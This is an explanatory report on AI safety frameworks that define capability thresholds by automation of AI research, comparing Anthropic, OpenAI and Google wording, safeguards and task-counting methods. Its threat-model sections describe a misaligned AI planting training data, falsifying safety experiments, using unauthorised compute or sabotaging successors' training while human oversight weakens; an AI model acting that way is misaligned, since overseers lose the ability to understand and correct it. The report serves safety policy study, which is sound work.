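# AI capability thresholds defined by the automation of work: what counts as a task, whose work is replaced, and how it is measured

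## What an automation threshold is and why safety frameworks use one

An automation threshold is a level of AI capability that a developer defines by the work an AI system can do in place of people, or by the effects of its doing that work. Several AI companies use these thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protection. They apply them mainly to AI research, the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems, because a model that could do this work might help build its successors.

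Automation thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers tie levels of model capability to required safeguards. The first company piloted such a policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. It reports that nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, and its table of the threats they cover shows that six address AI research or self-improvement. In California, Senate Bill 53 now legally requires large developers to publish a framework and to define in it the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for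 general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

A capability threshold is a stated level of capability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or make a new decision. Developers derive it from a threat model, an account of how a model could plausibly lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind, in a passage that METR quotes, describes tracing the main paths to severe harm and then finding the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. Testers can look for those capabilities before any harm occurs. OpenAI uses two levels, "High", at which a model needs safeguards against misuse before release, and "Critical", at which it needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The difference matters for AI research because a company can use a model in its own research without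 ever releasing it.

### What crossing a threshold sets off

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the position of an imaginary developer, has an unusually concrete entry for AI research. A model reaches the tier when it can complete, half the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or when it can make researchers more than twice as fast. What the developer must then do depends on the stage:

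- Before developing such a model, it secures the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. The template uses a scale from the research organisation RAND and asks for its third level, meant to stop most malicious attackers, with added protection against insiders and against the model copying itself out. The developer also tells governments, safety organisations and the public what the model can do.
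- Before letting its own staff use the model, it limits and logs what the model can change in code and data, and tests whether the model can get round those limits. It also writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration of AI capabilities. A governance board and an outside organisation should approve it.
- Before releasing the model, it arranges to monitor how customers use it to speed up AI development elsewhere.

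METR warns that these measures may not be sufficient for their tier, and it does not present the template as its ideal.

In 2026 an OpenAI model crossed a threshold, though for cybersecurity rather than AI research. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded with isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of the weights, and a pause on any Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold, the company's first to be placed at that level. OpenAI had therefore restricted work on the model some weeks before the finding, because it could not rule out a crossing. It is less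 clear how much the threshold contributed to the wider slowdown. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the largest planned run, but OpenAI announced these after another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Thresholds also differ in how firmly they bind the developer once crossed, so judging one requires reading its consequences as well as its definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's own plans alongside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. For automated research, the industry recommendations include a strong argument that neither teams backed by leading states nor the developer's own insiders, including its chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing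 the model. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Its own plans consist of security research projects, logs of all critical development activity, systematic checks on the model's behaviour, and published risk reports with outside review. It makes a firmer commitment for the case where it has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make the strong argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

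### How automated research could become dangerous

A weapons threshold can be defined by a harmful act, but an automation threshold covers tasks such as fixing a bug in a training script, which harms nobody and which AI companies want their models to do well. Developers define the automation threshold in terms of work because the concern is how much of AI research is done by AI and what happens as that share grows.

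Two papers set out the threat model in some detail. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a two-day workshop with 20 participants. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The papers largely agree on the following chain of events.

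Competition gives companies a strong reason to hand research tasks to agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) once agents can handle them. This shift is well under way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the company's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June 2026 agents still put in less effort than people. Agents wrote code, ran experiments and did some troubleshooting, but rarely did high-level planning.

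AI progress could speed up if better models do more of the research that produces better models. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Agents could improve the algorithms behind AI, including those that make them good at improving algorithms, or they could generate training data, learn from it and so become better at generating more. Clymer and colleagues call both hypotheses speculative and are highly uncertain whether either would lead to rapid improvement.

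New capabilities then arrive before the safeguards for them. Developers need time to test protections, and governments need time to notice a threat and respond. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the American and British government institutes tested models only before outside release, so they could have missed a jump in capabilities inside a company. Theft also becomes more serious, because a model that can do research could keep improving after it is stolen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that progress might then outrun monitoring and safety work, according to the news report *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

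Human oversight also weakens. Toner and colleagues note that researchers already struggle to understand fully what AI systems produce. If AI did more of the work, people would have less material they could understand and less time to read it. An AI system with goals its developers did not intend could take advantage of this to plant something in training data, falsify a safety experiment, or use the company's computers for work nobody authorised.

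A company could hand most of its research to AI agents and lose track of how its models are developed, even if the research goes no faster. Clymer and colleagues therefore define two thresholds. A company crosses the first when doing without AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The second concerns speed, and they say AI may never cross it. It is the point at which agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills.

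Only the first step of the chain is based on observation, and the rest are based on arguments. The CSET participants broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration was possible and worth preparing for, but they differed widely on how likely it was.

A developer could also define thresholds without referring to work. Pachocki proposed common limits for the industry based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* took up the proposal and argued that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive threshold. Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, but by itself it does not measure how much of a company's research a model could take over, which is what the threat model depends on.

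### The view that this is ordinary tooling

Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI in research as just a mundane extension of existing software, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to digital spreadsheets. Those changes automated a great deal of work, but people still ran the projects.

The disagreement is partly about what happens to the work that AI cannot do. The workshop report describes four possibilities, including three that it calls "explosion", "fizzle" and "expanding pie". In the "explosion" model, AI takes over a growing share of research, the boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold and far beyond, and obstacles are overcome soon after they appear. In the "fizzle" model, AI also takes over a growing share, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the process, and capabilities level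 off. In the "expanding pie" model, people repeatedly find that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so people remain central even if progress is very fast.

The remaining model takes its name from Amdahl's law, a computer science rule for how much a process speeds up when part of it gets faster. If a share *p* of the time goes to steps that become *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if AI does 80 hours of a 100-hour research project ten times faster, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 hours, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up could never exceed five.

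OpenAI's finding that agents rarely do high-level planning fits the Amdahl picture and the early part of an explosion equally well. Toner and colleagues regard this as a general difficulty, because each camp has assumptions that let it explain away contrary evidence, so data on automation may not settle the matter in advance. Someone who expects fast progress points to the rising share of automated tasks, and a sceptic replies that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check. A developer writing a threshold cannot wait for the argument to end, but it can at least avoid wording that makes sense only if one camp is right.

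### Tasks, jobs, roles and what a team produces

People use "AI can automate AI research" to describe very different situations, largely because they have different units of work in mind. A task is a unit of work with a stated start, result and standard of success, such as fixing a particular bug. A job is everything one employee is responsible for, including unwritten duties such as noticing that an experiment has become pointless. A role is a kind of job that many employees share. Toner and colleagues describe two main roles at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor the runs, fix bugs and build datasets. The roles overlap in practice. A team's output is what its members deliver together, such as a trained model, and it depends on priorities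 and handovers as well as each member's work.

If a model automates nine of the ten tasks in an engineer's job, it has not replaced the engineer, who still has to do the tenth. The team's output may rise a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether the tenth task becomes a bottleneck. Even if a model could replace every scientist and engineer, the company would still have to raise money, hire staff, and buy and run hardware.

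Research labour, the work done by people or AI systems, is also different from research progress, the resulting improvement in AI systems. Anthropic notes in a footnote to its threshold that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress, since twice the input need not produce twice the result. Experiments need computing power as well as labour, so a company short of computing power gains little from more labour. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but by then they had more computing power as well as more help from agents, and the number of experiments doesn't measure how much they learned. A company could therefore cross a threshold defined by labour without making faster progress. In the expanding-pie model, it could also cross a threshold defined by progress while still employing all its researchers.

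### The sentence that every automation threshold completes

Wording is harder than it looks. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, and within six weeks Anthropic (2026) had published a clearer definition of its AI research threshold, after readers pointed out language that needed clarifying. It helps to treat any such definition as a sentence with five blanks:

An automation threshold specifies what work a model must be able to do, whose work it is, how well and at what cost the model must do it, and what evidence is needed to show that it can.

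The choices follow in that order because each depends on the earlier ones. How well the work must be done depends on whose work it is. A price means little until that standard is fixed, because a model that is cheap to run becomes expensive if people must constantly check its work. Evidence comes last so that the test fits the definition. A threshold stated as a speed-up requires the same choices, with a rate of progress as its standard.

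Here is an invented example, which no company uses:

> The model can replace the twelve engineers on the company's data team in preparing training data, from a researcher's written request to a dataset the researcher accepts. Researchers reject no more of the model's datasets than they rejected of the team's last year. The model gets no human help between request and delivery, and it costs at most twice as much as the team. The company shows this in a three-month trial in which the model handles a randomly chosen half of all incoming requests.

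Small changes to this threshold can greatly change what a model must do to meet it. If it said "one engineer" instead of twelve, the model would no longer have to keep up with a whole team's requests or decide which to handle first. Without the cost limit, a model could meet the threshold even if it spent far more on each dataset than any company would pay. If the company replaced the trial with fifty old requests from its archive, the test would be quicker and could be repeated on each new model, but it would include only requests that somebody had already found clear enough to fulfil.

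The invented threshold is also too narrow to protect anyone, because a company could automate all its data preparation and still rely on people for every decision about what to train and why. The first blank must name work whose automation would speed up AI progress or weaken human oversight of it.

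## Choosing what the threshold measures: replaced workers, added help or faster progress

A developer writing an automation threshold has to choose early on what it will measure. A model meets a replacement threshold when it can do all the work of a named person or group. It meets an assistance threshold when it helps people as much as a named kind of assistant would. A company meets an acceleration threshold when AI speeds up AI progress by a stated factor. Between them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use all three. The choice affects how early a warning comes and which dangers the threshold misses.

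### The wording in force

The table covers the AI research levels in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Developer and level | What must be true | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first route | Its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Replacement |
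| Anthropic, second route | It observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research | Acceleration |
| OpenAI, High | The model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Assistance |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | The model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | Replacement |
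| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | The model brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months | Acceleration |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Google has used the model to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than historical rates | Acceleration |
| Google, automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | Replacement |

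Anthropic and OpenAI each join two kinds with an "or", so either one is enough. Google keeps them as separate levels with different safeguards.

OpenAI's leading indicator is the hardest to classify. The company describes its Critical level as fully automated AI research, which suggests that it measures replaced workers. But an agent could be a better scientist than anyone at OpenAI and still be unable to do the engineers' work, and the wording doesn't make clear whether such an agent would count.

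Anthropic's threshold formally covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now the company evaluates only AI research, because AI systems are probably strongest there and the field is easier to assess.

OpenAI's wording may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework to suit future models and to connect its safeguards across training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes most of the framework as dating back to 2023, but the AI research levels are newer, since OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category only in version 2, in April 2025. At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework for its new safety-case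 practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Version 2 appears to be the current text on AI research.

### Replacing the people who do the work

Once a model crosses a replacement threshold, the pace of research should depend less on how many good researchers a company can hire and more on how many copies of the model its chips can run. Google recommends its strongest security at the automation level because anyone with unrestricted access to such a model and enough computing power might quickly reach far more powerful capabilities.

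A replacement threshold can in principle give warning before the danger, since a company can test what a model is able to do before handing over any work. But the warning can come late, because the model has to be able to do every task, including the most awkward. In the earlier example of a project that went 3.6 times faster, people still had to do 20 of the 100 hours of work, so the model had not replaced them. A company with only a replacement threshold could speed up most of its projects that much and still not reach it. How far below the threshold it remains depends on whose work the threshold covers, and Google's "any team" is a much smaller group than Anthropic's entire research staff.

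A replacement threshold also misses careless delegation, because it measures what a model can do, and a company under competitive pressure may hand over work that the model does badly. The people who used to do that work then stop following it closely, even though no test would show that the model could replace them.

### Helping the people who do the work

An assistance threshold gives the earliest warning of the three. OpenAI describes its High level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By then, it wants to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that the Critical level will require. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the April 2025 version in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, calls the High level "not too high" on the grounds that models below it aren't frightening with respect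 to self-improvement.

It is hard to tell when a model has reached this threshold. OpenAI never gave every researcher a human assistant in 2024, so it has to estimate how much that would have helped and compare the model's actual effect with that estimate. An assistant for every researcher would double the research staff, but output would less than double if the researchers still chose every experiment and everyone shared the same computing power. How much less is a matter of judgement, and careful people could easily disagree widely about it.

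It would be easier to count the hours that agents log. By that measure, each OpenAI researcher already has about three assistants. But the count doesn't measure whether any of the three works like a good mid-career engineer, or how much of their output the researchers throw away.

Assistance thresholds also lose their meaning as automation advances, because they are defined by the help a researcher receives. Once agents run whole projects and people mostly approve the results, "an assistant for every researcher" no longer describes how the company works, and the developer needs another threshold.

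### Speeding up progress

A threshold based on faster progress most closely tracks the danger that new capabilities will arrive before the safeguards for them. It also accounts for bottlenecks, since a company that automates half its engineering but lacks the computing power to progress faster rightly stays below the threshold.

The factor needs a careful definition because AI progress compounds. Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years' progress in one. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, so the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it grows by a factor of about 9 × 9 = 81 in a year, rather than 2 × 9 = 18.

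Anthropic requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the quickest such progress it has seen over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff, computing power or general productivity, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase. Google gives no factor and requires only that progress be "substantially accelerating from historical rates", so it will have to decide later what counts as substantial.

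The main weakness of acceleration thresholds is that they tend to detect a danger only after it has begun. A company can't see a new rate of progress until it has built several models to compare. Google's wording reflects this, since a model reaches the acceleration level only after it "has been used" to speed up development. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic admitted in a filing for its stock market listing that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to recognise one in time in future.

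Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" allows it to avoid the delay, as it did in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a further filing, dated 10 November, in which Anthropic declared that it had met the doubling threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The company had not observed the required acceleration from its current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card (a published safety report) for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns where the company's research is heading.

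Basing an acceleration threshold on a forecast makes it useful as a warning but harder for outsiders to check, since they would need to know what the company knows about its unfinished models. It also means that the company, rather than any particular model, crosses the threshold. A developer that attaches its safeguards to named models then has to decide what to do when no existing model qualifies.

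### Losing oversight at an ordinary pace

None of the three kinds of threshold directly measures whether people still understand and control the research, and they can lose that understanding and control even if the research goes no faster. Clymer and colleagues' test of dependence, which compares losing the AI agents with losing half the researchers and engineers, comes closer. It resembles an assistance threshold in reverse, because it measures the agents' help by the effect of removing it. The test shows how much the company relies on agents, which is a reasonable sign of how hard it would be for the company to stop using them if something went wrong.

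Anthropic and Google cover part of the gap with separate levels that don't depend on automation. Anthropic has one for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. It expects this level to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. Google has a lower level for models that are stealthy enough, and aware enough of their own situation, that without further safeguards Google could not rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. OpenAI wants to go further and have the first of its proposed industry-wide thresholds focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

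### Pairing a leading indicator with a lagging one

OpenAI calls one half of its Critical level, a superhuman research agent, a leading indicator, meant to give a warning before research speeds up. The other half is a fivefold speed-up in research, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator because it is meant to confirm that the speed-up has already happened.

The case for using both a capability test and a measure of progress is that they fail in different ways. A capability test may miss a dangerous model because its tasks are unlike real research, or because the testers did not get the best out of the model. A measure of progress does not depend on those tests, so it picks up any acceleration they missed. But a company short of computing power could have a model able to run its research and see no change in speed until new chips arrive, and only the capability test would detect this.

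Joining the two indicators with "or" reduces missed crossings but increases false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a capability test misses 30% of real crossings, a measure of speed misses 20%, and each gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss the same crossing in only 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases, but at least one gives a false alarm 19% of the time. Joining them with "and" would cut false alarms to 1% but miss 44% of real crossings. For a threshold that protects against severe harm, "or" is usually the better choice, provided that a false alarm leads to a review and some delay rather than the end of the company's whole programme.

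It is doubtful that the two checks are independent when the same company runs both, with the same staff and the same interest in the result. OpenAI's leading indicator also has to be met before its lagging one, and it might not be. In the Amdahl picture, where AI speeds up most of the work and people do the rest, progress could become much faster before any agent was a superhuman scientist, so the lagging indicator would be met first.

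Google sets "alert thresholds", based on test results, expert judgement and other information, which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the critical level is and prepares a response. If progress speeds up, it may run the tests more often or move the alert threshold. For AI research, Google also uses information about its own progress, because it considers outside groups unlikely to put significantly more effort into the work than it does. Anthropic has no equivalent for its automated-research threshold, though it writes that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter safeguards may be sensible. OpenAI's High level partly serves as an early warning, but the good assistant it describes is far less capable than the superhuman scientist described by the level above.

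### The case against OpenAI's Critical level

In May 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, made three main objections to the Critical level: it is triggered too late, nobody can measure it, and OpenAI alone decides whether a model has reached it.

The objection about timing starts from the fivefold speed-up. If "several months" means six, research advances by 30 months at the 2024 rate before the lagging indicator is triggered, and the post's figure is roughly three years. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary six months multiplies the effective scale of training by three, so six months at five times the pace would multiply it by 3^5, or 243.

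That calculation assumes a sudden jump to five times the old speed, and a gradual rise would be worse. Suppose the pace of research doubles every six months until it reaches five times its starting level, then stays there. After six months the pace has doubled, and the company has made about nine months' worth of progress at the old rate. After 14 months the pace is five times the starting level, and the company has made about 35 months' worth. If "several months" means only three, the indicator fires after 17 months, when the company has made about 50 months' worth. A threshold set at double the starting pace would have fired 11 months earlier.

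OpenAI could reply that the lagging indicator is only a backstop, since the leading indicator is enough by itself. That depends on what "superhuman research-scientist agent" means. The post takes it to mean a model that already does AI research better than the best people, which would also be too late to act on. OpenAI could also point to its High level, which comes much earlier, and to its handling of Astra, when it restricted work before it had established that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. The Astra case shows that OpenAI can act on a suspicion, but not that it would do so for self-improvement, where the framework gives it less to test. The objection about timing therefore succeeds against the lagging indicator, and against the whole level unless OpenAI adopts a test for the leading indicator that a model would meet sooner.

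The complaint about measurement is also fair, and OpenAI's own rules strengthen it. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for severe harm. Yet it defines a generation of models only by example (the step from its o1 model to o3), and it doesn't specify how to compare two such steps or what test a superhuman scientist would have to pass. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI stated in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening. That seems likely, but an outsider can't confirm it without an agreed test.

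Other developers' thresholds are also vague in places. OpenAI names a factor, a baseline year and an example, while Google names none of these for its acceleration level. Anthropic has a lower factor and a fuller definition, but says it cannot yet describe in advance, in highly specific detail, the evaluations that will decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

Lowering the speed-up factor makes the measurement problem worse. The post cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, of how long training algorithms take to double in efficiency, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If efficiency normally doubles every nine months, then at twice the pace it doubles every 4.5 months, which is at the edge of that interval and so hard to distinguish from the normal rate. At five times the pace it doubles every 1.8 months, which is well outside the interval. The post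 favours Anthropic's factor of two, which conflicts somewhat with its call for a measurable threshold. A single measure of speed is unlikely to give a developer a signal that is both early and clear.

The post instead proposes that an independent body evaluate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. OpenAI would halt when METR's estimate of the horizon at 50% success passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. The advantages are that a developer can commit to the number in advance, somebody else would measure it, and it should change before the company's overall rate of progress does.

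The threshold would still need careful wording. Two months could mean about 350 working hours or about 1,460 hours of calendar time. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, as the post assumes, models would reach the longer one about seven months after the shorter. The evaluators would also need test tasks that take skilled people two months each, and enough people willing to attempt them for comparison. A model that succeeds in half its attempts to write a conference paper might not be able to speed up a company's research.

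The third objection is about who decides whether the threshold has been crossed. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluator. Better wording of the threshold would not add an outside evaluator, but it would give one something definite to check.

### What each threshold sets off

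A developer's choice of threshold matters only as much as the safeguards attached to it. The frameworks differ more here than in their definitions.

| Level | Security of the model's weights | Use and release | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Controls that meet OpenAI's High standard | Nothing listed for this category | Continues |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards and controls |
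| Google, acceleration | RAND level 3 recommended | Safety case and internal review before release or high-risk internal use | Continues if Google judges security adequate |
| Google, automation | RAND level 4 recommended, for the whole field | As for acceleration | As for acceleration |
| Anthropic, either route | Ambitious security research in its own plan; roughly RAND level 4 in its advice to the industry | Development logs, checks on model behaviour, tests of safeguards, risk reports with outside review | Continues, unless Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close |

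A model reaches OpenAI's High level by working alongside every researcher in the company, yet the framework then requires only better security against theft. For cybersecurity, the High level also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, before large-scale internal use. Such safeguards seem at least as relevant to a model that helps build its own successor. In practice, OpenAI now does more than its framework requires. Since the Hugging Face break-in, it has monitored all internal deployments in which a model uses tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

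The Critical level has the strongest consequence in the table and the least detail. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet decided how to respond to Critical capabilities. A halt "until we have specified safeguards" leaves open how good the safeguards must be, and the people specifying them are likely to be in a hurry to resume work.

Google asks for less security at the acceleration level than at the automation level because it expects acceleration to come from several models working within a company's own systems and routines. A thief who took only one model's weights would then gain much less than one who stole a model that could do a whole team's work by itself. Other developers could use the same reasoning.

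Anthropic lists more safeguards than either, but some are only loosely related to the threshold. One is to become better at getting around its own safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the corresponding goal, which concerned filters against chemical and biological weapons, in October 2026. That work is valuable but offers little protection against research that moves too fast for people to follow.

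All three companies allow themselves to do less if competitors do less. Google may accept a lower level of security if it matches what others apply to similar models. Anthropic does not promise to follow its recommendations for the industry if other companies don't. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable protection, though it must acknowledge this publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

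Of these safeguards, only OpenAI's halt and Anthropic's conditional delay limit the speed of research, even where the threshold measures speed. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted such a limit outside its framework. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days.

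A fixed wait has a larger effect when research is faster. In OpenAI's example of a Critical speed-up, a new generation of models arrives in four weeks, five times as fast as in 2024, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks then. If a two-week wait added its full length to each generation, each would take six weeks and the speed-up would fall to about 3.3 times. A 60-day wait would reduce it to about 1.6 times. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

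## Deciding what counts as one task

Whichever kind of threshold a developer chooses, people usually measure progress toward it as the percentage of work that AI already does. To calculate that percentage, they have to divide the work into units. Economists who study automation use tasks as the unit, and most attempts to measure what AI can do in a job have followed them. But the same AI system, doing the same things in the same week, can appear to have automated none of a researcher's work or more than 80% of it, depending on how one divides the week into tasks and weights them.

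### Tasks in labour economics

In *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, the economist Autor (2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. A job is then a bundle of tasks that can be separated. Older models of production gave labour and machinery fixed roles, so they could not easily describe a machine that takes over part of a job and makes the person better at the rest. Autor's example is the airport check-in counter, where machines hand out boarding passes and also help the remaining agents find alternative flights.

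Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, used this idea to explain how computers had changed American jobs. Computers replaced people in tasks that follow explicit rules, and helped them with problem-solving and complex communication. Acemoglu and Autor, in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011), built a more general model in which each task goes to machines or to workers at one of three skill levels, depending on who or what can do it most cheaply. A company may therefore leave a task to people even though a machine could do it, because people are cheaper. Nissan, for instance, used far fewer robots in India than in Japan because Indian labour was cheap.

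This model represents tasks as points on a line from 0 to 1. The line has infinitely many points, so the tasks can't be counted, and a "share of tasks" is a length of the line. This works in theory, where the economist decides how the tasks are arranged along the line. But anyone measuring real work has to divide it into separate tasks, and the model doesn't specify how to do that.

Researchers have divided work into tasks in many different ways. Autor complained that there were almost as many classifications of tasks as papers about them. The choice also affects the results. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports that estimates of the share of jobs at high risk of automation fell to between 9% and 14% across the rich countries of the OECD once Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at tasks instead of whole occupations.

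The task also doesn't have to be the smallest unit. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) points out that work-measurement specialists broke jobs into elemental motions a century ago, while studies of AI usage and exposure have not divided work more finely than the task. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) treats the choice of grain, or how finely to divide work, as a prominent challenge. It uses the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's definition, which measures the size of a piece of work by the time and energy people need to produce it.

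### One act or several

Philosophers have long argued about the closely related question of how many things a person is doing when several descriptions of their behavior are true.

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagines a man pumping poisoned water into a house's supply. He is moving the pump handle, refilling the supply and poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe holds that these are all true descriptions of one action. Donald Davidson agreed. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar in a single action, but alerts the burglar unintentionally.

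Alvin Goldman takes the opposite view. He argues that if two descriptions refer to the same act, whatever is true of the act under one description must be true of it under the other. His example in *Action and Crime* is a pianist, Ned, whose playing puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. Ned's playing woke Molly, but it seems false that his putting Dolly to sleep woke her, so Goldman concludes that his playing and his putting Dolly to sleep are different acts. Anscombe and Davidson's view faces a similar puzzle about time, since the man at the pump moved his hands before he poisoned anybody, and an act cannot come before itself. An obvious drawback of Goldman's view is that it greatly multiplies the number of acts.

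The philosopher Hornsby suggests a middle position between them that suits a task list fairly well. When Mary turns on the light by flipping the switch, she does two things with one action. Similarly, a list might have separate lines for "start the training run" and "test whether the new method helps", and a researcher may do both by starting a single run. If an AI system starts that run instead, a company that counts lines will credit it with two tasks for one piece of work.

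A developer does not have to settle this dispute, because even Goldman, who counts the most acts, doesn't measure work by counting them. The legal philosopher Michael Moore objected that Goldman's view would make even the laziest people very busy. Goldman replied that how busy someone is depends on the energy, exertion and attention that a series of actions takes, which has no simple relation to the number of acts.

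It is also hard to decide how finely to divide work over time. Michael Thompson argues that a person who pushes a stone from one place to another also pushes it half of the way, a quarter of the way, and so on without end. Other philosophers dispute what follows from this, but even the first few divisions make research tasks hard to count. Writing a training script includes writing the part that loads the data, which includes writing the function that reads a file, and any of these could be listed as one task.

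Whoever writes the list of tasks also decides what the AI has to get right, because the standard of success depends on how each task is described. An AI system told to "start the training run" succeeds when the run starts, but one told to "test whether the new method helps" succeeds only if the comparison is fair. A system could type the same commands in both cases and pass under one description while failing under the other.

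### The same week counted five ways

A hypothetical researcher works a 40-hour week. She spends 16 hours coding, 8 running experiments, 8 analysing results, 4 choosing what to try next and 4 coordinating with colleagues. An AI system can code, run experiments and analyse results as well as she can, but it can't choose what to try next or coordinate with colleagues.

| How somebody divides or weights the week | Calculation | Share that AI does |
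|---|---|---|
| Five tasks, by number | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Five tasks, by hours | 32 of 40 | 80% |
| Coding split into eight tasks, by number | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| Choosing and coordinating split into four tasks each, by number | 3 of 11 | 27% |
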